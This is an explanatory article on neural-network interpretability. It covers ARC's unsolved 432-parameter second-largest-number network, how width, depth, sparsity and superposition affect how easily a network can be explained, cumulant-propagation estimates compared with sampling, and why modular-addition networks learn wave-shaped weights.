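Leave-one-out maximums are useful because the maximum drops only when the largest number is left out, and it then drops to the second-largest. In the last column, neuron 7 shows that the maximum is 2 above the latest number, and neuron 1 shows that this gap disappears when the third-latest number is left out. The third-latest number, 5, must therefore be the largest, and the latest, 3, the second-largest.

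ARC extended the pattern by hand to a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate. By the formula above, it has 726 parameters. The trained network has only 16 neurons and is 95.3% accurate, so it either uses another method or fits this one into fewer neurons, perhaps by storing several quantities in overlapping groups of neurons (superposition).

### Where the analysis stops

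The five neurons together have 85 incoming weights. About 15 of these are close to +1 or −1 and the other 70 are close to zero, which is why the neurons are readable. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have much denser connections, so rounding their weights doesn't produce a short formula.

ARC also could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in its hand-built one. The hand-built network shows that leave-one-out maximums are enough to do the task well, but the trained network may not rely on them for its answers. There is good evidence that the trained network computes a running maximum as part of its algorithm, but how it gets from there to a position in the list is still mostly unknown.

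Rounding the weights is also a problem, because the real weights are only approximately whole numbers and ARC did not work out how much the differences matter. They matter more for the more complex neurons. Neuron 1 depends on four other neurons, each already slightly off, and the same rounding errors recur at each of the network's ten steps. The network is wrong on 4.7% of lists, and an explanation that rounds the weights might not reveal which ones.

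ARC considers its explanation incomplete mainly because it could not use the explanation to estimate the network's accuracy well. It expects a solution to combine the search for recognisable neurons with the case-checking and symmetries that worked on the smaller networks, and it expects that an algorithm would have to carry out most of these steps.

### What two readers found

Two readers worked on the problem in the comments on ARC's post. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and fitted a formula to the input that each receives from the rest of the network. The formula adds a multiple of the largest number so far to a multiple of the second-largest, which is replaced by zero if it is negative. Both multipliers depend on how many steps ago the largest number appeared. The formula fits with an R² of 0.992, though only about 0.95 for some subsets of the data.

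This is roughly what ARC's analysis predicts for neurons 1, 6 and 7. A leave-one-out maximum equals the largest number, or the second-largest if the largest is the one left out, so the multiples should switch depending on when the largest number appeared. The fit confirms the pattern on the real activations and adds neuron 8 to the group. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the pattern, had not looked at most of the other neurons, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

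The second reader, Martin Keane, studied the whole network. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, its accuracy rose to 100%. The mistakes therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any part of the network sharply reduced its accuracy, so each of the 11 unexplained neurons is probably needed.

Keane describes the network's memory as a kind of wheel. If the 16 activations are treated as the coordinates of a point, that point moves along a spiral as the network reads the list. Its angle records how long ago the important numbers appeared, and the output matrix converts the angle into a position. The network also has to distinguish between two very similar cases, one where the largest number comes before the second-largest and one where it comes after. A second signal, about a quarter the size of the first, separates them by raising the logit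 for one of the two positions and lowering the other. Both signals use the same few directions in activation space, which may be why individual neurons are so hard to interpret.

In reply, ARC asked whether he could turn this argument into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in the activations. ARC added that he seemed to be getting close.

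Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step for each of the 90 possible placements of the two largest numbers. Once these are known, all the later steps for a given placement reduce to a single matrix, in which only a few directions matter. Three directions explain 94% to 98% of the variance in the logits when the larger of the two numbers comes first, and one direction explains 87% to 93% when it comes second.

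He was not sure that this was what ARC had asked for, and it seems to fall short. His calculation includes only the two largest numbers, and with only those two the network is always right. An estimate of the network's accuracy based on this calculation would presumably be close to 100%, which is about 4.7 percentage points too high. Estimating the accuracy by running the network on about 20 random lists typically gives an error of the same size.

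### The challenge and its status

ARC's challenge is to design a method that mechanistically estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy and "matches the performance of random sampling in terms of mean squared error versus compute". This applies the matching sampling principle to a single network.

The network's small size makes the challenge harder, because sampling takes so little compute. One list takes 2,880 multiplications (272 at each of the ten steps and 160 for the logits), so a laptop can run 10,000 lists in a fraction of a second. A method that needs a billion operations to reach the same precision would fail the challenge, however insightful it was.

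A single estimate could also be right by luck, or because the method's designer already knew the answer was 95.3%. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the method's squared error over many noisy versions. Testing it on networks trained from different random starting points would be better but take more computation. AlgZoo includes five more networks of the same design, and a good method should work on those too. ARC says success on this network, or on most of the larger ones in AlgZoo, would be a major research breakthrough.

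No solution seems to have appeared. ARC's blog had not announced one by 12 November 2026, and the two readers' comments are the only detailed public attempts that we know of. In June, Mike Winer of ARC (2026) wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of the broader problem of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He thought that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

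Much of the public effort has gone into an easier problem. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition to predict the average activations of a network's neurons from its weights, more accurately than sampling does with similar computation. The networks have random weights, so they contain no learned algorithm to discover, though AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal. The competition's networks are much larger than anything in AlgZoo. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the second, with a deadline of 17 October 2026, used 16 layers of 1,024.

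A security engineer who blogs as jamesrahenry and came 133rd of 311 in the first phase reports that well-designed sampling continued to outperform pure formulas. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the exact value and found that even this version would have placed only about fifth. In nearly all the final reports, participants said that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction, and one participant, who wrote an 82-page report, never opened a code editor.

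AI agents are therefore already doing this kind of research, and ARC's own researchers use AI extensively, according to *Returning to ARC*. But we found no report of a sustained attempt by AI agents to reverse-engineer the 432-parameter network. It may still be unsolved partly because few people have worked on it, and it could be solved fairly soon if somebody made it a priority.

### A missing story or a missing estimate

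The claim that nobody understands this network could mean that no person can explain how it works, or that no method can deduce its accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling. ARC's challenge is only about the second meaning, so a calculation that nobody can follow could meet it. Keane's wheel could also be extended into a complete, readable explanation of all 16 neurons and still give a worse estimate of the accuracy than testing the network on a few hundred random lists.

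The 432-parameter network currently has neither an efficient estimate nor a complete readable explanation, since the existing explanation covers five neurons well and the rest only in outline. Nobody has published a short formula that can replace its logits, as one could for the modular-addition network. For now, it would therefore also fail the looser test that Nanda and colleagues used, so ARC's higher standard doesn't fully explain the contrast between the two networks. But researchers have put much more effort into modular addition, which several groups have studied for more than three years.

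A network this small that stays opaque counts against the claim that having few parameters is enough to make a network understandable. ARC's results become less complete as its networks grow from 10 to 32 to 432 parameters, which seems to support the milder view that more parameters make a network harder to understand. But the lists also grow, from two numbers to three to ten, and the added steps probably matter more than the added parameters.

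A network with 16 neurons that reads only two numbers would have 304 parameters, almost ten times as many as the largest network that ARC more or less understands. But for any given first number, each neuron switches on or off at only one value of the second, so there are at most 17 regions when the first number is positive and 17 when it is negative. A researcher could go through all 34 regions, as ARC did with six, and calculate the network's accuracy exactly. The 432-parameter network has only 128 more parameters, all in the output matrix. The difficulty comes from applying the other 304 to a list of ten numbers instead of two.

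## When more parameters make a network easier to account for

ARC's 432-parameter network applies most of its weights ten times in a row, but its parameter count includes each weight only once. Besides parameter count, a network's size can be measured by its width (the number of neurons in a layer), its depth (the number of layers, or of steps in a recurrent network) and the number of possible inputs. Extra depth usually makes a network harder to explain, while extra width can make it easier, even though width adds parameters faster than depth does.

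### Four measures of size

Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of parameters, because each matrix between two hidden layers gets twice as many rows and columns. Doubling the number of layers only doubles the count. Doubling the number of steps in a recurrent network adds no parameters, unless the output needs more parameters to handle the extra steps, as it does in ARC's networks.

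| Network | Parameters | Hidden neurons | Layers or steps in a row | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 226,688 | 512 | 1 | 12,769 |
| Permutations of five objects | about 142,000 | 128 | 1 | 14,400 |
| Second-largest of three | 32 | 4 | 3 | unlimited |
| Second-largest of ten | 432 | 16 | 10 | unlimited |

The network that nobody can fully explain is far narrower and has far fewer parameters than the modular-addition network, but it is deeper and has more possible inputs.

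An explanation of a network is easy to check when the network has few possible inputs. Running all 12,769 pairs through the modular-addition network takes seconds and reveals any counterexamples to a proposed explanation. But a network with too many inputs to list can still be explained. ARC's ten-parameter network accepts any two real numbers, and six regions cover all the possible pairs.

Depth matters because it can multiply the number of regions. For example, a layer of two ReLU neurons can compute 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½), which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If this output goes into a second copy of the layer, the second copy's input goes from 0 to 1 and back, so its output rises and falls twice. Two layers therefore give four straight pieces, three give eight, and ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, give 1,024. A single layer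 of 20 neurons could give at most 21 pieces, since each neuron adds at most one bend.

Few networks come close to this maximum. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that, in networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the total number of neurons. A large number of regions is also an obstacle only if someone has to check them one by one. The ten-layer example has 1,024 pieces, but it can be explained in one sentence by saying that each layer folds the line in half.

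### What is provably hard

Complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, supports the view that bigger networks are harder to explain. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares several types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions, such as how many inputs would have to change to get a different answer.

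For a single neuron, it is easy to find the smallest number of input changes that flips its answer. Suppose a neuron has four inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, and answers "yes" if the weighted sum is at least 6. With all the inputs at 1, the sum is 11. Switching off the inputs with the largest weights first gives a "no" in the fewest changes. Switching off the first leaves 6, which is still a "yes", and switching off the second as well leaves 3, so it takes two changes. The same method works for a neuron with a million inputs.

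A hidden layer makes the question much harder, because its neurons can check many conditions at once. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. A network with one such neuron per condition can be built to output "yes" only when every neuron outputs 0, meaning all the conditions hold. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest change that turns a "no" into a "yes" could then quickly tell whether a long list of conditions can all hold together.

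That problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case, and one that did would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that seem equally hard. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found the same split for the opposite question of how many inputs can change without affecting the answer. Fast methods exist for single neurons and for decision diagrams (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions), but the question is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers. Barceló and colleagues also found theoretical signs that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones.

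Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied a question closer to reverse engineering in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They asked how hard it is to find circuits, which are parts of a network that can do a job without the rest. They proved that finding the smallest circuit is intractable in many versions of the problem, and that several kinds of approximation are too. But it is tractable to remove neurons from the whole network one at a time until the answer changes. The last circuit that worked contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though a much smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network.

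These proofs are about the worst case as networks grow, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to explain. ARC's 432-parameter network has only 16 neurons, so a computer could test all 65,536 subsets of them. But removing almost any part of that network sharply reduces its accuracy, so the smallest circuit is probably most of the network, and finding it wouldn't help much. The 512 neurons of the modular-addition network have about 10^154 subsets, far too many to test, but Nanda and colleagues didn't need to test them because they found the algorithm by noticing waves in the weights.

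The hard cases in such proofs are also networks that somebody designed to encode a puzzle. Training might produce equally hard networks, but the proofs don't imply that it does. They do rule out a fast method for finding the smallest circuit in every network, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. Researchers who look for circuits therefore have to rely on regularities in the particular networks they study.

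### Crowded neurons

A network can also be hard to read because it has too few neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to keep track of three features of an object: whether it is red, whether it is round and whether it is large. The neurons in this example have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. Each feature that is present adds two numbers to the activations:

| Feature | Added to neuron 1 | Added to neuron 2 |
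|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Round | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Large | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three pairs of numbers, plotted on a plane, point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the feature's number for that neuron, adds the results and applies ReLU. If the object is only red, the activations are 1 and 0. Red then scores 1, while round and large both score −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the two neurons have stored three features without error.

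The scores become inaccurate when several features are present at once. For an object that is red and round, both scores are 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to zero and the information is lost. This hardly matters if the features are rare. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 1% of the cases where any feature is present. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together in more than half of such cases.

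This is superposition, and the best-known account of it is *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer neurons and then recover it. The networks stored more features than they had neurons when the features were rarely active, but kept only the most important ones when the features were active most of the time.

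Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. In the example, neuron 1 responds to all three features, so no short description of it is correct. With a third neuron, each feature could have its own neuron. The layer would have nine weights instead of six, but six of the nine could be zero, so it would be easier to understand because fewer connections would matter. ARC's 16-neuron network may be crowded in the same way, since the clean version that ARC built by hand needed 22 neurons.

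Extra neurons don't guarantee that a network will be easier to explain, though. When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks and changed nothing else, the number of competing explanations rose steeply. Nothing in ordinary training favors giving each feature its own neuron, even when plenty of neurons are available.

### Networks with most weights held at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so it could not take part in many calculations at once.

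To measure how understandable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

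One circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes a piece of text to match the one that opened it. It has twelve components and nine connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

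At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of parameters, including those set to zero, the larger model could have smaller circuits without predicting any worse. A likely reason is that a larger model has more possible places for the few nonzero weights allowed.

This comes closer to a fair test than comparing ARC's network with the modular-addition network does, because the tasks stayed the same while the number of parameters changed. It is evidence against the view that every additional parameter makes a network harder to reverse-engineer. A defender of that view could reply that size should be measured by the number of non-zero weights. Even by that measure, how hard it is to understand the way a model does a given task depends on how many connections take part in that task, and the model's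 total number of non-zero weights does not determine this.

Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping their sparse models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The circuits they found explain only how the models do 20 narrow tasks, and the evidence for these circuits comes mainly from ablation.

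### Averages over many neurons

Width can also help someone who doesn't know what any single neuron does. A sum of many small, mostly unrelated contributions closely follows a normal distribution, even if the individual contributions don't. So the more neurons a layer has, the more accurately a few summary numbers describe what it passes on.

ARC has turned this into a method, which Wu and colleagues there published in May 2026 as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network of plain hidden layers without attention. Their networks have random weights, and the inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution. The aim is to calculate the average of each output over all possible inputs for one particular network.

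The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many inputs and average the results. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, makes the estimate without running the network. It calculates how the first layer's activations vary from input to input, uses the result to do the same for the second layer, and continues to the output. Cumulants are the numbers that describe this variation. The first-order cumulants are the averages. The second-order ones are the variances, which measure how much each neuron varies, and the covariances, which measure how far two neurons vary together. Third-order and higher cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution.

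Three neurons are enough to show what each order contributes. The inputs x and y are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neurons are:

- A = ReLU(0.6x + 0.8y)
- B = ReLU(0.8x + 0.6y)
- C = ReLU(A − B)

The task is to find the average of C. The sums inside A and B are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so A and B each have an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Their difference has an average of 0, but the average of C depends on how much that difference varies.

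| Information used | Estimated average of C |
|---|---|
| Averages and variances, treating A and B as unrelated | 0.33 |
| The covariance of A and B as well | 0.077 |
| True value | 0.056 |

The covariance makes a large difference because A and B rise and fall almost together, so A − B is usually small. The second estimate is still too high because it treats A − B as normally distributed, when A − B is exactly zero for about 45% of inputs, where the sums inside A and B are both negative. Higher cumulants can capture this departure from normality. They are less important in a wide network, because a neuron in C's position adds hundreds of terms with random weights, and the departures from normality largely average out.

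Wu and colleagues found that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/n^K, where n is the width. Doubling the width therefore halves the squared error if the method tracks only averages (with one extra number for the total variance), and divides it by eight if the method tracks cumulants up to the third order. The method needs adjustments to handle the variance of each neuron, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, unlike the covariance between two different neurons. When Wu and colleagues removed these adjustments, the error no longer fell with width.

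Higher-order cumulants take a lot of computation. The third-order cumulants of 256 neurons form a table with 16.8 million entries. Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to store such tables, which reduces the computation by a further factor of about n.

### How much faster than sampling

With this compact form, the method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling does at width n. Wu and colleagues proved this under several conditions:

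- The depth stays fixed while the width grows.
- The error is an average over many random choices of weights.
- The neurons apply a polynomial instead of ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect that the proof can be extended.
- The required squared error is no more than about 1/n². At width 256, that is roughly the precision of 65,536 samples.

They also tested the method on ReLU networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers. Each has 327,680 weights, more than the modular-addition network and about 760 times as many as the network that ARC cannot explain. For a reliable reference, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. The best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and at some budgets they were more than 100 times as efficient.

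ARC's method had a larger advantage over sampling for rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues made the last layer output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was the small probability of exceeding 3. About 5,700 random samples would almost always miss an event that happens once in 570,000 inputs. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's method estimated such probabilities with a typical error of less than 30%.

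These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method is often slower than sampling in running time because ARC did not seriously try to optimise the code.

The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four layers about 10 to 100 times. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, doubling both depth and width would leave this limit on the error unchanged but quadruple the number of weights in each matrix.

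The result is one case of ARC's matching sampling principle. ARC had also hoped to prove the stronger claim that deduction from the weights can always do strictly better than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found.

### A public contest on deeper networks

According to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the method breaks down as networks get deeper. ARC and AIcrowd set up the challenge partly for this reason, and ARC was confident that others could improve the method. Participants could use any technique, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

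That expectation proved wrong in the first phase. AIcrowd reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | Weights | Depth divided by width | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's main test | 256 | 4 | 327,680 | 1/64 | Cumulants |
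| Contest, first phase | 256 | 32 | 2.1 million | 1/8 | Variations of sampling |
| Contest, second phase | 1,024 | 16 | 16.8 million | 1/64 | Cumulants, by a participant's measurements |

The sampling methods that did well in the first phase were more sophisticated than plain random sampling. The networks have no constant offsets, so doubling an input doubles the output, and only the input's direction matters. Several teams therefore chose 66,048 directions spread as evenly as possible instead of at random. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports one team's measurements, in which random inputs gave about 2.9 times as much error as these directions. The same team's improved cumulant method still had about eight times the error of the evenly spread directions at the 32nd layer.

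The team also found that the error grew roughly as the depth to the power of 2.7 when the method tracked third-order cumulants, and to the power of 4.1 when it tracked fourth-order ones. These exponents are close to the 3 and 4 in ARC's conjecture. Because the error grows faster with depth at higher orders, adding more orders doesn't fix the method in a deep network.

In the second phase, cumulant methods were far ahead. A participant who posts as 504aldo described the results in *Everything we tried* in September 2026, when his entry was around tenth. The contest score is the error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, and his was about 200 times better than the score he measured for pure sampling. AIcrowd does not seem to have published this phase's final ranking, which depends on a further run on unseen networks.

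His account also shows why depth adds so much computation. Each ReLU layer introduces new departures from a normal distribution, and the method has to carry them through all the later layers. In a network with 16 layers, it tracks as many as 15 of these contributions at once. Leaving out one made the final error about four times as large. ARC's third-order method, as published, would have used 3.7 times the contest's budget, so much of his work went into compressing the older contributions.

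The number of weights rose eightfold between the two phases, and deduction replaced sampling as the better approach. The greater width and the smaller depth probably both contributed. In a separate comparison of analytic formulas with sampling, jamesrahenry varied width and depth independently. Sampling became the better method at about 24 layers when the width was 64, but only beyond 48 layers when the width was 1,024. The two approaches performed almost equally well at the size used in the first phase, so the leading entries' advantage came from better sampling.

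### What training changes

The networks in ARC's tests and in the contest are untrained, so estimating their average outputs accurately does not involve explaining a learned algorithm. The method also depends on their randomness, which makes higher-order effects mostly average out.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out that training can make particular higher-order effects important. ARC's ten-parameter network is a simple example of how much can depend on an unlikely detail. It is accurate because two combinations of its weights are almost equal, which a method that treated the weights as random would not predict.

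In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used the method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They adjusted the weights to reduce a calculated error instead of one measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason they give is that the method's guarantees hold only for random networks, and a partly trained network is no longer random.

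ARC plans to give the method "advice", a record of the higher-order effects that matter in a particular network, and to update this advice after every training step. One version of the plan would describe the trained weights as random draws from a more structured distribution. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that is practically impossible to undo. The structure would then be in the scrambled result instead of in the weights.

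Averaging over many neurons can still work after training if training arranges the neurons regularly. For example, the hidden layer of the modular-addition network that Yip and colleagues studied approximates an integral, and more neurons with evenly spread phases bring the approximation closer to the exact value. These neurons are far from random, and a researcher has to discover the pattern in their phases before the averaging is useful.

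## What makes a task simple enough

Adding two numbers modulo 113 and finding the second-largest of ten numbers are both simple by everyday standards, but researchers can largely explain only the trained network that does the addition. The task explanation can still be right if "simple" has a narrower meaning. There are at least five candidates:

- A task is short to state if a sentence or a few lines of code define it.
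- It has few possible inputs if a computer can easily run the network on all of them.
- It has a known algorithm if people could write down a method for it before anyone looked inside the network.
- It is exactly solvable if some setting of the network's weights gives the right answer for every input.
- It has a symmetry if a fixed change to the inputs always changes the answer in a fixed way. In modular addition, adding 1 to either number always adds 1 to the answer.

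### Four meanings that fall short

Finding the second-largest number in a list is easy to state and has a known algorithm. A programmer would track the two largest numbers so far and their positions, updating them as each new number arrives. A recurrent network also reads one number at a time, so its architecture suits this method. But *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the trained weights may not carry out an algorithm's steps even when the architecture matches them. The modular-addition network doesn't use the familiar method either. It adds angles, whereas a programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more.

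Having few possible inputs makes an explanation easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee that there is a neat algorithm to find. Stephen Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), describes two networks that he trained on secret labelling rules and asked other people to reverse-engineer. One was a transformer that labels pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, the same 12,769 pairs as in modular addition. Its rule computes a score for each pair (x, y):

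1. Start at 0, and add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to the score.
4. If y is less than 133 − x and the score is below −3, add 5.5.
5. The label is 0 if the score is negative and 1 otherwise.

For x = 4 and y = 9, the first three steps add 3, −2 and −5, which makes −4. The fourth step raises the score to 1.5, so the label is 1.

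Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out how the network labels most pairs, but they did not recover the rule and argued that recovering it from this network was infeasible. They found that almost all of the computation happens in the embeddings, the hidden layer applies a simple function to the result, and attention contributes very little. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" and concluded that the network labels a pair by interpolating from nearby pairs. He still wanted to know why its mistakes cluster along the curved boundaries between labels.

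So far, solving a task exactly has not been enough to make a network understandable either. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports a two-layer transformer that computes a^b modulo 41 with 100% accuracy. Although there are at most 1,681 input pairs, its author, Huu Danh Nguyen, was still investigating how the network computes the answers. This is weak evidence, because the result is preliminary and few people have looked at the network. A network also does not have to be exact for people to understand it. ARC's ten-parameter network gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong, and ARC's explanation predicts that error rate.

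### Symmetries that a network can share

Symmetry separates the cases better. In modular addition, shifting the two inputs can turn any pair into any other, so no pair is special. These shifts also apply to a network that has a separate table of weights for each input. Moving every row of one table by one place, and every row of the output matrix to match, rearranges the weights without changing their sizes or the network's accuracy.

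The second-largest task also has many symmetries. Rearranging the list moves the answer along with the second-largest number, and ten numbers have about 3.6 million arrangements. But a recurrent network cannot share these symmetries. The first number's effect passes through the recurrent matrix nine times and the last number's effect never does, so no rearrangement of the weights can swap the two positions. The network does share one other symmetry with the task exactly. Because it has no constant offsets, doubling every input doubles every logit and leaves the answer unchanged.

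The two smaller versions of the task also have the sign symmetry of ARC's hand-built two-neuron network, which may have helped ARC. With three numbers, the second-largest is the middle one, and it stays in the middle when all the signs change. A recurrent network gives the same output if its inputs and input weights all change sign together. With ten numbers, changing all the signs turns the second-largest into the second-smallest, so the old answer does not determine the new one.

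| Task | Short to state | Possible inputs | Known algorithm | Exact solution | Symmetry the network can share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Yes | 12,769 | Yes | Yes | Relates all pairs |
| Composing permutations of five objects | Yes | 14,400 | Yes | Yes | Relates all pairs |
| Second-largest of two | Yes | Unlimited | Yes | Yes | Scale and sign |
| Second-largest of ten | Yes | Unlimited | Yes | Unknown with 16 neurons | Scale only |
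| Casper's secret rule | A few lines of code | 12,769 | Yes | Unknown at this size | None apparent |
| a^b modulo 41 | Yes | At most 1,681 | Yes | Yes | Weaker than addition |

The last task has less symmetry than addition because adding 1 to b multiplies the answer by a, so the effect depends on the other input.

### Why the best solution consists of waves

Mathematicians can sometimes use a task's symmetry to predict what a network will learn. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues did this for modular addition in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). A network's margin on an input is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, and its overall margin is the smallest of these over all inputs. Larger weights give larger margins, so comparing networks fairly requires holding the total size of their weights fixed.

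An earlier theorem covers training that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest total of loss and penalty approach the largest possible margin for the size of their weights. Researchers can therefore study the network with the largest margin instead of following the whole course of training.

Morwani and colleagues studied networks with a single hidden layer. Each neuron has one weight u for every value of a, one weight v for every value of b and one weight w for every possible answer c. It adds (u + v)² × w to the logit for c. If there are at least 4(p − 1) of these neurons, or 448 for p = 113, every network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

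- All three lists of weights in a neuron are waves with the same single frequency.
- Every available frequency appears in at least one neuron.

Mixing frequencies is wasteful because it reduces a neuron's average contribution to the margin. Expanding the square gives u², v² and 2uv. On average over all pairs, the first two terms raise the right and wrong answers equally, so only 2uv × w affects the margin. A frequency contributes to this average only if it appears in all three lists, and its contribution is proportional to the product of its three amplitudes. If a neuron of fixed size divides its weights evenly between two frequencies, each amplitude falls to 0.71 of its single-frequency value and each product to 0.35. The two products add up to 0.71, so the mixed neuron contributes 29% less than one with a single frequency.

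Symmetry lets the proof go from averages to individual pairs. Shifts turn any pair into any other, so the proof starts from the guess that all pairs are equally hard. It then combines the neurons that do best on average so that every pair has the same margin. No network can do better on its worst pair, because that would raise the average above its maximum. The combination needs every frequency so that all the wrong answers get the same score, as in the example modulo 7, where each scored −0.5.

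The waves come from the task's symmetry together with a preference for small weights. The task alone does not require them, since Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network with the same kind of neurons that adds correctly without favouring any frequencies, though its margin is smaller. The same method applies to other groups, where it predicts weights built from representations, as Chughtai and colleagues had found in their permutation networks.

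The theorem relies on several assumptions that do not hold for the modular-addition transformer. It assumes a network without attention or constant offsets, whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, and which trains on every pair. It also assumes that training finds the best possible solution under a tiny, unusual penalty that adds up the cubes of the neurons' weight sizes. The transformer trained on only 30% of the pairs, and it uses five frequencies, while the theorem requires all 56. The theorem therefore helps explain why the transformer uses waves, but not why it uses so few frequencies. Morwani and colleagues also found waves in a network that adds modulo 71, using ReLU and a more ordinary penalty.

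A predictable solution can still require a very large network. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to sums of k numbers modulo p, using neurons that raise their input to the power k. Their proof requires at least 2^(2k−2) × (p − 1) neurons. For four numbers modulo 47, the minimum is 2,944, and a network of that width did learn all the frequencies in nearly equal shares. For ten numbers modulo 113, the minimum is about 29 million, though Li and colleagues say fewer neurons may be enough.

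### How each neuron settles on one frequency

The margin theorem describes the best solution but not how training reaches it. He and colleagues studied how squaring neurons train when they start with very small weights and learn from all pairs. At first, all the logits are close to zero, so the network gives every answer about the same probability. In this state, the neurons hardly affect one another's training. The frequencies within a neuron also develop separately, because the product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero over the numbers from 0 to p − 1.

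A neuron starts with a little of every frequency, and the frequencies then compete. A frequency grows faster if the phase of its output wave is close to twice the phase of its input wave, and training also moves the phases towards this alignment. Growth accelerates, since doubling a frequency's input and output weights quadruples its rate of growth. Suppose two frequencies start at the same size, but one is misaligned and grows half as fast as the other at any given size. If the alignments stayed fixed, the slower one would only have doubled by the time the faster one became very large.

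The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency dominates each neuron. In the networks that He and colleagues trained to add modulo 23, there are 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, so every frequency dominates at least one neuron. In ReLU networks, one frequency also dominates each neuron, but weak waves remain at multiples of that frequency. The wave at three times the dominant frequency is about a ninth as strong as the main one.

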